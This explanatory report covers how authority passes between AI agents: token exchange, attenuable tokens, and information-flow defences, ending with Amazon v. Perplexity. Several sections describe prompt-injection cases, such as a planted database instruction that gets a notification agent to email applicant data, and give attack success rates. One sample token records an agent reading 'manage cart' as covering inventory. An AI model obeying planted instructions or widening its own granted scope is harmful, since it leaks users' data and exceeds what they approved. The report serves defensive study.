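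## How authority passes from one agent to another

Suppose Ana's coding agent starts a helper to run the project's tests, and this test runner has to read the repository. The coding agent could give the test runner a copy of its access token, but the copy would carry all of the coding agent's authority. A separate token with less authority and a record of where that authority came from would be safer. An authorization server can issue such a token, and in some newer designs the coding agent can make one itself.

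### Token exchange and the tool's log

In OAuth, the server issues this token through token exchange (RFC 8693). The coding agent sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token represents Ana, whose authority the agent wants to pass on, and the actor token identifies the test runner. The server checks both, applies its own policy and issues a new token, which might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
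  "aud": "https://code.example",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "repo:read",
  "exp": 1796637900,
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-runner",
    "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
  }
}
```

The `sub` field names Ana, and the outer `act` names the test runner, which is acting for her now. The inner `act` names the coding agent, which acted before the test runner. In a longer chain, the earliest actor is the most deeply nested. The token works only at the repository, allows only reading and expires at 10:05 UTC on 7 December 2026.

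If the coding agent sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation rather than delegation. Suppose the test runner opens a file of customer data at 10:02. What the repository can log depends on how the test runner got its token:

| How the test runner got its token | What the repository can log |
|---|---|
| It received a copy of the coding agent's token | The coding agent, acting for Ana, read customers.csv |
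| The coding agent exchanged a subject token only | Ana read customers.csv |
| The coding agent exchanged a subject token and an actor token | The test runner, acting for Ana, read customers.csv; earlier actor: the coding agent |

Only the third entry tells Ana which program opened the file and which of her clients started it.

Jones and colleagues require the repository to base its access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors in the chain as information. The repository can therefore accept the test runner and refuse a different helper, but it can't refuse the test runner on the grounds that the coding agent started it. The authorization server has to enforce a rule like that when it issues the token. A `may_act` field in the subject token can help by naming a program eligible to act for Ana.

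A careless exchange can also grant more than the agent needs. A request that lists two scopes and two services asks for every combination:

{read, write} × {repository, file store}

An agent that uses one exchange to request read access to the repository and write access to the file store would also get write access to the repository. Using two separate exchanges avoids this. The exchange also doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If Ana revokes the coding agent's token, the test runner's token stops working before it expires only if the server has kept a record linking the two.

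### Crossing from one company to another

The test runner may need a build service that another company runs, and that company's authorization server has no reason to accept a token from Ana's. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026) address this in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*. The exchange takes four steps:

1. The test runner exchanges its token at Ana's authorization server for a short-lived signed grant, addressed to the build company's authorization server.
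2. It presents the grant to that server.
3. The build company's server verifies the grant and issues its own access token.
4. The test runner calls the build service with this token.

If the build service needs a third company, the same steps repeat at the next boundary. ID-JAG, which lets an employer approve connections centrally, follows the same pattern.

DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, writes that the receiving company then knows who authorized the request and what that person was allowed to do. The specification doesn't define a format for the information that one server passes to the next, so the receiving company knows this only to the extent that the two companies have agreed on a format. It also has to trust the first company's server. Of the methods for passing authority between agents, this one is the closest to becoming a standard after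 token exchange. As of August 2026, the IETF had approved it to become a Proposed Standard, and it was waiting for the RFC Editor.

### Transaction tokens

A single request can also pass through many services inside one company. When Ana's scheduler moves a meeting, the calendar may call a room-booking service, which calls a notification service. If the scheduler's access token were forwarded with each call, every service that received it could do anything the token allows.

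A transaction token covers only the operation in progress. The company's transaction token service issues the token when the request arrives and records in it the user, the operation and the operation's details. In an example from *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), the token is for a purchase of 100 Microsoft shares and lasts five minutes. An internal service can exchange a transaction token for a new one, but the new token must name the same user and transaction and cannot have a broader scope.

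Raut's draft adds to each token the names of the agent that started the chain and the agent now acting, along with the number of agents so far. The token can also carry the lowest trust rating of any agent in the chain. If an outside agent rated "low" triggers an internal agent rated "high", the transaction stays "low", so an untrusted agent can't get a higher rating for its request by sending it through a trusted one.

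Raut's draft uses the `act` field differently from token exchange. In Raut's tokens, `act` always identifies the agent that got the original access token, and a separate field identifies the current agent. In token exchange, the outer `act` identifies the current actor. A service that applied the token exchange rule to one of Raut's tokens would attribute the current agent's actions to the original agent after the first handover. McGuinness's actor profile is meant to make the use of `act` consistent across token types.

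Transaction tokens are less settled than identity chaining. The base specification was still a working-group draft in May 2026, when Raut published this version of the agent extension. The extension is an individual submission, and that version was due to expire on 23 November. DeCock describes another draft that would combine the two methods. A company would exchange its transaction token for a grant that omitted internal details, so a partner would never receive the token.

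### Tokens that a holder can narrow

All these methods need a server at each handover. If the coding agent starts a dozen helpers, it has to make a dozen exchanges, and it can't start any of them safely while the server is down. An attenuable token lets whoever holds it make a narrower version without contacting the issuer.

The macaroon, which dates from 2014, does this with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code. Suppose the calendar has a secret root key K and wants to let the scheduler move Ana's meetings next week. It writes an identifier for the permission and a caveat, which is a condition on its use:

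id = "move events in ana-work"

caveat 1 = "new date is from 7 to 11 December"

It then computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat 1)

and gives the scheduler the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀. The scheduler wants a helper to move some meetings without inviting anyone, so it adds a caveat of its own:

caveat 2 = "no new guests"

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat 2)

The helper receives the identifier, both caveats and s₂. When it asks the calendar to move a meeting, the calendar does the following:

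1. It computes s₀, s₁ and s₂ again from K and the text in the token.
2. It compares its result with the s₂ that the helper sent, and refuses the request if they differ.
3. It checks the request against both caveats, and refuses it if either fails.

The helper can add a third caveat because it already has s₂, which is all it needs to compute s₃ = HMAC(s₂, caveat 3). To remove the second caveat, it would have to present s₁, which it has never seen and can't compute from s₂. If it deletes or edits the text of a caveat and keeps s₂, the comparison in step 2 fails. Adding the caveat "any date is allowed" doesn't expand its authority, because the earlier caveats still have to hold.

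This protection depends on the scheduler keeping s₁ secret. If a planted instruction causes the scheduler to send s₁ to the helper, the helper can use the older token, which lacks the second caveat.

The calendar needs K to recompute the chain, and anyone with K can also compute s₀ and issue a permission with no caveats. That is harmless if the calendar checks only its own tokens. But if Ana's four tools all accepted tokens made with one root key, someone who broke into the file store could forge permissions for her mail. The tools could use separate keys, but then one token couldn't cover several tools. They could instead ask the issuer to check each token, but then the issuer would again have to be online.

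With public-key signatures, the issuer signs a token with a private key, and the tools verify it with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. Biscuit, an open token format, uses these signatures and, like a macaroon, lets holders add limits to a token. Each block of the token contains a new public key, and the token carries the private key that matches the one in the latest block. To add a limit, a holder writes another block, signs it with that private key and replaces the private key with a new one. The next holder can't remove the block, because signing a replacement would require the private key that the previous holder removed.

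### Three versions for agents

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds on Biscuit. The first block of a token for a chain of agents sets the permissions, a spending limit, an end date and the number of handovers allowed. Each agent that passes the work on adds a block with the recipient's name, narrower limits and a reason. In one example, an orchestrating agent may search and may send email, with a budget of 500 cents. It allows a research agent only to search, with a budget of 100 cents. The search tool checks the whole chain itself.

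Verifying a chain of five handovers takes less than a millisecond, and each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes. In ten runs with two agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, or 0.086%. These tests ran on one machine, so the timings exclude network delays between tools.

AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in a security test, which made 100 attempts at each of six kinds of attack, such as using a tool outside the permission or presenting an expired token. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds but missed handovers beyond the permitted depth and handovers with no stated reason. Repeating a fixed check 100 times adds little, so this is closer to six tests than 600. The requirement to state a reason is also AIP's own, and an agent can satisfy it with a false reason.

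AIP's budget doesn't cap what the helpers can spend in total. AIP compares each handover with the one before it and doesn't track spending. The orchestrating agent could therefore give ten helpers 100 cents each, twice its own ceiling, and all ten tokens would pass verification. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

OAuth's token exchange can record the original delegation chain in nested `act` fields, contrary to Prakash's claim that it leaves no record. A stronger criticism is that only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token.

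Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use signed tokens that cover one action on one resource. If a parent token allows action a on resource r, with a budget of b calls, an expiry time e and d further handovers, its holder can create a child token only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

Suppose the coding agent may read the repository 20 times before 10:30 and pass this access on through two handovers. It could give the test runner five reads until 10:05 and allow one further handover. The test runner could then give access to one more helper, which couldn't pass it on.

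Because the resource must stay the same, the coding agent can't limit the test runner to the test folder. It would need a separate token for that folder, whereas it could add the limit directly to a macaroon or a Biscuit token. The conditions also compare each child only with its parent, so by themselves they don't stop a parent from giving its full budget to each of two helpers.

A gateway in front of the tools checks every signature, limit and revocation from the latest token back to the first. This takes about 0.15 milliseconds for a chain of three levels. The gateway rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. That shows the rules work as written, but nine attempts by the system's designers don't show how well it would resist a determined attacker.

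Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "delegation capability tokens", which adapt macaroons so that one agent can pass limited authority to another. According to Prakash, it is a position paper with no protocol or implementation, so it has no test results to compare with those of AIP and AgentCap. If its tokens keep the macaroon's shared root key, every tool that checks them could also forge them.

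### Whether authority always has to shrink

In all these token designs, an agent can pass on only authority it already has. Hardt objects that this rule would block some legitimate work. If Ana's assistant books a flight, the booking service has to ask a payment processor to charge a card. Neither Ana nor her assistant could charge the card directly, so the permission to book that they pass on doesn't include permission to charge it.

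The objection is sound, but it concerns authority that doesn't come from Ana. The booking service charges the card under its own agreement with the processor, and Ana's permission is only the reason for the charge. The subset rule can still apply to all the authority that comes from her. The service's own authority needs a separate check, or the service could become a confused deputy. In AAuth, Ana's person server makes this check by comparing each step with the task she approved.

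AAuth is stricter about an agent's own helpers. A helper has its own identity and key, but only the coding agent can request tokens for it from the person server. The server decides based on the coding agent's grant, so Ana doesn't have to approve each helper. A helper can't start helpers of its own. The coding agent can therefore refuse or limit every request, but it has to be running whenever the test runner needs a new token.

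### Whether the token should carry the chain

Specialists also disagree about whether the tool should see how authority reached the agent that calls it. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) want the access token to include a signed record of each handover. They object that the `act` claim lists only names, not what each agent allowed the next one to do, and that the authorization server writes it alone, without proof that the delegating agent agreed.

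The proposed `delegation_chain` field would hold one record per handover. Each record names both agents and the time, and can include the permissions passed on. The authorization server must sign it, and the delegating agent should too, although its signature is optional. If both sign, someone who breaks into the server can't forge a handover by the coding agent, and the coding agent can't later deny one it made. Without the agent's signature, the record again depends on the server alone.

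Earlier versions of AAuth recorded the chain of agents in an `act` field, but Hardt removed it because no recipient had a use for it. The agent that calls a tool signs its own request, so the tool can already identify its immediate caller. The tool has no relationship with the agents further back and no basis for evaluating them. Sending the chain would also disclose to the tool which AI products Ana uses. The person server keeps the chain instead, since it approves every step.

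The token exchange rule supports Hardt's first reason, because tools following it already ignore earlier actors when deciding access. But Liu and colleagues intend their record mainly for auditors, who can use it even if the tool doesn't. If the person server holds the only copy, an intruder there could rewrite the history, and Ana would have no other copy to check it against. Under AAuth, the repository's log also wouldn't record that the test runner works for her coding agent, so she would have to look that up at the person server.

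*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers profiles that disclose the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. Having that choice would suit Ana better than one rule for every tool. Her employer's repository could receive the full chain, since the company probably knows which clients she uses, while an outside build service could receive only the test runner's name. This proposal and the `delegation_chain` draft are individual submissions whose current versions expire in December 2026.

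### What a valid chain leaves open

A valid chain proves who passed authority to whom and within what limits, but not that the last agent is doing what Ana wanted. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026), an earlier version of the delegation-chain proposal, includes a sample token that shows the difference. The user approved the sentence "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". The assistant then gave a second agent authority over both the cart and inventory operations, and the second agent passed an inventory check to a third. A note in the token records that the assistant had interpreted "manage cart" to include inventory.

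Such a token can grant more than the user asked for even when every signature is genuine and each agent has less authority than the one before. Software added the extra authority when it turned the user's sentence into permissions, and later checks only compare permissions with one another. Checking stock is probably harmless, but the token would also pass these checks if the assistant had interpreted the sentence to include placing orders.

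The last agent can also misuse a permission that everyone understood correctly, for example if a planted instruction misleads it. Prakash says AIP cannot prevent agents from misusing the permissions they were granted, including when they work together.

AgentCap adds checks on the action itself. Each call must include a purpose from a fixed list, but the model chooses it, and an attacker can influence that choice. The more useful check traces where sensitive values came from. For example, AgentCap blocks a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted content, such as a document the agent has read, but allows it if the user also named that recipient.

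Suresh and Gao tested these checks on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of tasks with planted instructions:

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

On tasks without attacks, the protection lowered the share that agents completed by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each set of tasks in advance, and some of the remaining attacks succeeded through values or sources those policies had left out. Someone would have to write similar policies for Ana's tools.

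These benchmarks test one agent at a time, so they don't measure whether the protection still works after one agent hands a task to another. Suresh and Gao leave to future work the problem of tracking where information came from after an agent summarises it or carries it into another session. If Ana's chat assistant summarises a stranger's invoice and passes the summary to a helper that makes payments, the helper may treat the stranger's account number as part of its instructions.

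## How separate grants combine through shared tools

A customer tells Ana in a confidential email that it is about to change suppliers. Her chat assistant, which is allowed to read her mail and write to her file store, saves a summary of the message in a project folder. Her coding agent is allowed to read the file store and publish to a public repository. It later uses the same folder to update the project's public documentation and publishes the customer's plans.

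| Step | What the tool checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The chat assistant reads the message | A mail token with `mail:read` | Allowed |
| 2. The chat assistant saves the summary | A file store token with `files:write` | Allowed |
| 3. The coding agent reads the folder | A file store token with `files:read` | Allowed |
| 4. The coding agent publishes the page | A repository token with `repo:publish` | Allowed |

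All four checks are correct. Ana never gave one client both `mail:read` and `repo:publish`, so she could review her grants one at a time and find nothing wrong. Each token covers a single step, but the harm comes from the whole path:

mail → chat assistant → file store → coding agent → public repository

Nobody has to attack either client for this to happen, although a planted instruction could make it more likely.

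Pieces of information that are harmless separately can also be harmful when combined. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contact data to infer a relationship that no single source discloses. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents each contribute part of a protected record, and each part passes its own check. Reviewing the combined parts blocked all 480 prohibited uses, while the agents still received 459 of the 480 objects they were entitled to.

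### Who can observe the whole path

To stop the leak at step 4, something has to connect it with step 1. Most of the components involved can't:

| Component | Steps it can observe |
|---|---|
| Mail server | 1 |
| Chat assistant | 1 and 2 |
| File store | 2 and 3 |
| Coding agent | 3 and 4 |
| Repository | 4 |
| A gateway in front of all four tools | 1 to 4 |

An authorization server issues the tokens but usually observes none of the steps.

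Ana could also close the channel between two clients in advance. Such a channel exists wherever one client may write and the other may read. If she restricts the coding agent to a folder that the chat assistant can't write to, this channel closes and nobody has to monitor it. But someone has to compare grants that may be stored on four authorization servers to find such channels, and Ana may have connected both clients to the file store so that they could share work.

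### Forbidden combinations and shared budgets

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a list of forbidden combinations to an agent's permissions. A gateway records the type of every action in a session. If X is the set of forbidden pairs, the gateway refuses a new action a when the session already contains an action of some type t with

{t, type(a)} ∈ X

If X contained the pair {read mail, publish}, an agent that had read Ana's mail could no longer publish. Longer rules forbid ordered sequences, such as read, write, then send, so they also apply to an agent that copies data to an intermediate file before sending it. When an agent starts a helper, the helper inherits all of the agent's restrictions and may receive additional ones.

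The gateway also keeps budgets for the session, including limits on irreversible actions and computing costs. What a parent has already used counts against its helper's limits. If Ana allows three irreversible actions and the coding agent has used two, its helper can take only one. Muruaga's proof covers a single line from parent to child, so two helpers of the same parent share the limit only if the gateway keeps one counter for both.

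Muruaga tested the rules by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attack had already manipulated the model. On AgentDojo, the rules reduced the success rate of attacks that sent data out from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. They also lowered the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions and by 13.9 points otherwise. The protection depends on a complete list of pairs. On another benchmark, removing one pair raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks from zero to 39.9%.

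The most important result for Ana is an attack that the system allowed, which read data in one session and sent it in another. Muruaga acknowledges that the rules don't cover this. Ana's chat assistant and coding agent would normally have separate sessions. A gateway could merge the sessions, but it records only types of action. So once the assistant had read any email, even a lunch invitation, the coding agent couldn't publish anything for the rest of the session.

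*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* has a similar gap. Its rule forbids one session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that reaches outside or changes something. The session keeps these properties even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced them, and helpers inherit them, but they can't follow data to an unrelated client. Read strictly, the rule would stop the chat assistant at step 2, since saving a file changes something, but it would also prevent the assistant from ever saving a summary of Ana's mail.

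### Policies over the history of events

A more precise policy asks whether the mail actually influenced the published page. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, which records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with links that show which events influenced which. Its policies use Datalog, a language for querying databases. A rule for Ana's case might look like this, with names made up for the example:

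```
private(E)  :- reads(E, mail).
private(E2) :- private(E1), influences(E1, E2).
deny(E)     :- publishes(E), private(E).
```

The first line marks every mail-reading event as private. The second also marks every event that a private event influences, directly or indirectly, and the third blocks any publication marked private. An unrelated email no longer prevents the coding agent from publishing.

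This works only if the graph has a link from step 2 to step 3, where the data passes from one client to the other. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) creates such links by matching a logged write to a storage location with a later read of the same location. The matching requires no guesswork when one system logs both the write and the read. If the chat assistant's maker and the coding agent's maker keep separate logs, each has only half the graph, and neither half shows a violation of the rule.

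*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts a shared checkpoint in front of agents built in different ways. In their example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses it in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. The checkpoint translates every pending action, whether a tool call or a tap on a phone screen, into a common format. It also stores sensitive values when a tool returns them. If a phone number from Ana's contacts later appears in an outgoing email, the checkpoint can recognise the number without relying on the agent to report its source.

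On 1,220 recorded actions from AgentDojo, the checkpoint caught 96.59% of the unsafe ones and wrongly interfered with 1.96% of the safe ones. It covers only actions that pass through it within one session. A paraphrase of the customer's message would be harder to match than a phone number.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the data. A confidentiality label can list who may read something, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. When an agent combines several items, the result gets the most restrictive label:

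readers(result) = readers(item 1) ∩ readers(item 2) ∩ …

An action is safe for confidentiality only if everyone who would receive the result is allowed to read it. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. A reply based on both messages may be read only by people allowed to read each of them, which is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. Ana's customer similarly expects only Ana to read its message, but anyone can read a public repository.

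*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that tracks both kinds of label within one agent. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A separate model without tools can answer limited questions about the text, such as whether an email requests a meeting. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy.

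On AgentDojo, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES. But the protection also reduced the number of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o could complete when nobody was attacking:

| Type of task | No protection | Labels and policy checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
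| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text restored much of the performance lost with the checks alone, except in travel, where GPT-4o struggled with the variables. A reasoning model, o1, raised the travel figure to 68%. The policy was meant to cause many of the banking failures, because those tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy prohibits.

CaMeL separates planning from reading more strictly. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and under what conditions. A second model processes untrusted text but can't call tools. The program's interpreter tracks where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call.

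*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that several agents protected this way can still be unsafe together. In its demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents treated this instruction as untrusted text. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the email.

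Multi-CaMeL, the proposed fix, splits each message into an instruction, which can't contain anything derived from a tool's output, and a set of values that the receiving agent's planner never reads. Across five models, planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without either defense, so the test gives little evidence of how much the defenses help that model.

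On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. These losses therefore seem to shrink as models improve.

These experiments used no policies on where data could go, so they tested only whether an attacker could change an agent's plan. Both of Ana's clients followed their plans, so CaMeL in this configuration would have let the page through. Her clients also exchanged a file through someone else's service, whereas multi-CaMeL protects messages that agents send directly to each other.

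ChainCaps, from Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, comes closer to her problem. It is a proxy for MCP that records the destinations each piece of data may still reach. Suppose the customer's message may go to Ana's screen or a private folder, while the documentation template may also go to the public repository. A page that combines them keeps only the shared destinations:

{screen, private folder} ∩ {screen, private folder, public repository} = {screen, private folder}

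The proxy would therefore block publication if both clients used it and the restriction stayed with the saved file. In tests on 82 tasks with five models, attacks succeeded 25–68% of the time without the proxy and 0–4.8% with it, and agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. Those results relied on accurate descriptions of what each tool reads and where it sends data. In a separate test with naive descriptions, the proxy blocked only 27.3% of attacks, and agents completed half of the harmless tasks.

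| System | What it must observe | How its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded Agents | The type of every action in a session | One agent, and simulated chains of helpers |
| OpenAgentFlow | Every action, and the sensitive values that tools return | Mixed kinds of action within a session |
| FIDES | One agent's tool calls and results | One agent |
| Multi-CaMeL | Values and messages within a hierarchy of agents | A coordinator and its helpers |
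| ChainCaps | Every tool call and the data in it | Five models from three companies, tested separately |

None of these tests appears to have connected clients from different companies to one user's tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes a simpler gateway that labels tools instead of individual pieces of data, and leaves cases with several agents to future work.

### Getting labels from one company's client to another's

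A label follows the customer's message only if the chat assistant attaches it at step 2, the file store keeps it with the file and returns it at step 3, and the coding agent checks it at step 4. Microsoft's prototype carries labels in MCP's metadata fields, which other software can ignore. GitHub's MCP server can label results from public repositories as public and untrusted, and results from private ones as private and trusted. GitHub's command-line agent has experimental support for labels, but not yet for other companies' servers.

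MCP has no standard for these labels. GitHub and OpenAI staff have proposed trust and sensitivity annotations, but the proposal was a draft as of March (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on its own proposal.

A cautious default could protect Ana sooner. Microsoft suggests that a client could treat results from any tool that requires sign-in as private. Her coding agent would then mark everything from her file store as private and ask before publishing it, even if the chat assistant had attached no label. Only one of the two clients would have to change. However, Ana would also get a prompt for every legitimate page drawn from the file store, and people often approve such prompts without much thought.

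### When another client changes the resource first

Shared tools also let one client invalidate an approval that Ana gave to another. Suppose she opens `prices.pdf` at 10:00 and lets the chat assistant send it to a customer. At 10:02 the coding agent regenerates the file with next year's confidential prices, and at 10:05 the assistant sends the new version. Checking a fingerprint of the approved call won't detect the change if the call contains only the file's name.

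Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Operating systems can often prevent it by combining the check and the action in one indivisible step. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that agents have no equivalent, because time passes between their tool calls while they reason. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports that defences tested on a benchmark for these flaws reduced the flaws' frequency only from 12% to 8%.

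Version numbers offer a firmer solution:

1. Ana's approval records that she saw version 7 of the file.
2. The assistant asks the file store for `prices.pdf` only if it is still version 7.
3. The file store finds version 8 and refuses, so Ana has to look again.

If the version matches, the assistant has to send the copy it just received, because a second lookup could return a different version. Database researchers described this approach, called optimistic concurrency control, in 1981. It can be too strict, since even correcting a typo creates a new version. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) studies how precisely such checks can separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

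A check can also apply to the wrong object. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, which identifies the exact object a request refers to before authorizing it, then confirms at the time of use that the operation reaches that object.

Rules that forbid combinations of actions can also fail when requests arrive at the same time. If the chat assistant asks to read mail just as the coding agent asks to publish, two parallel checks may each find no record of the other action, so both requests go through. Muruaga's guarantee therefore holds only if the gateway admits actions one at a time, even when they come from different agents.

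### Authority that an agent acquires while working

Ana's grants cover the tools she connected, but a permitted call can create something new, such as a server, an account or an access key. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The payment, price and delivery receipt are all in order, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. OAuth authorized the request to create the computer, but nobody decided whether the agent could use the one it received.

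Spending limits don't solve this, because some resources are free. An agent limited to one active worker could register four free workers under different names. Refunding a purchase also doesn't cancel a credential that came with it.

Some cloud services already separate the two decisions. Amazon Web Services requires one permission to start a virtual machine and another to give it a particular role. Zhu and Wang propose a general procedure:

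1. The system approves the purchase or request and reserves any money it needs.
2. It sends the request to the provider.
3. It puts whatever comes back in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
4. It asks the provider what the resource can actually do.
5. It compares those powers with the task's limits and with everything else the agent already holds.
6. If they fit, it gives the agent a reference that works only through a broker, and keeps the real credential.

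The fifth step can also enforce rules about combinations of permissions. For example, an agent may hold permission to read sensitive data or to publish, but not both.

In a test with 18 prepared cases, both legitimate requests succeeded and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorized program. The design depends on providers describing what they create. Zhu and Wang examined 32 units of documentation and data from five sources, and none by itself contained all the information the system would need.

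Without such a procedure, new authority can spread from one client to another through Ana's shared tools. For example, her coding agent might receive a key for a test server that Ana never gave either client access to. If the agent saves the key in the project folder, her chat assistant can read it and may be able to use it.

### The cost of a component that observes everything

A gateway in front of all four tools could connect the email with the published page, but it would also hold a record of what Ana reads, writes, schedules and publishes through all three clients, which no single client or tool has today. Chen and colleagues' method adds a further risk, because a checkpoint that recognises sensitive values has to store them in some form. Anyone who broke into it would find some of the data Ana most wanted to protect.

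Muruaga's gateway refuses any action that it can't log. This keeps the record complete, but a failed log would stop all twelve of Ana's client–tool pairs. If the gateway allowed unlogged actions, an attacker could disable the log and then combine permissions unnoticed.

Labels require less information to be held centrally. A file labeled "only Ana may read this" doesn't have to reveal which email it came from, and the coding agent can check the label without learning what the chat assistant did. But every client and tool on the path has to preserve the label, and one that drops it can reopen the leak.

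An employer may already run a gateway and have the staff to protect it. Ana would probably have to trust another company to run hers. She could send only mail and publishing calls through it and let the others go directly to the tools. This would keep her calendar activity out of the gateway's record, but it would also leave out steps 2 and 3. The record would show that one client had read her mail and another had asked to publish a page, but not whether the page contained the message.

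## Law and government guidance on delegated access

The company that runs a service may object to an AI client even after the user has approved it. Amazon objected when Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet, a browser that could shop for its users. The dispute went to court. No court had applied the relevant precedents to AI agents before, according to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day.

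### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. If a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, it works roughly like this:

1. The browser loads Amazon's page in the user's account.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser follows them and sends the next request to Amazon.

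The Assistant has no credential of its own at Amazon and works inside the user's signed-in session, so it impersonates the user. This arrangement does not resemble an OAuth grant. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site.

According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) also objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect customers' passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon sued in November. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined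 its advertising.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which is the main US anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser had accessed accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. That 2016 decision went against a company that kept using Facebook accounts with the account holders' permission after Facebook had told it to stop.

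The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned her order on 4 August. It held that the CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the decisive fact was that the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did so directly. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

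| | District court, March | Ninth Circuit, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who accessed Amazon's computers? | Perplexity | The user |
| Was the user's permission enough? | No, because Amazon had refused | Not decided |
| Could the Assistant keep shopping? | No | Yes, for now |

The appeals court found that Perplexity wasn't the one accessing Amazon, so it didn't decide whether a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. It also judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on an early record.

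The result depends heavily on where the software runs. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that a developer could still be liable if its servers contact a website directly or if it has more control over its agent. Suppose Ana gives two clients the same shopping errand and the same permission, but one drives the browser on her laptop while the other drives a browser in its developer's data centre. The ruling is likely to protect the first client's developer, but it may not protect the second's.

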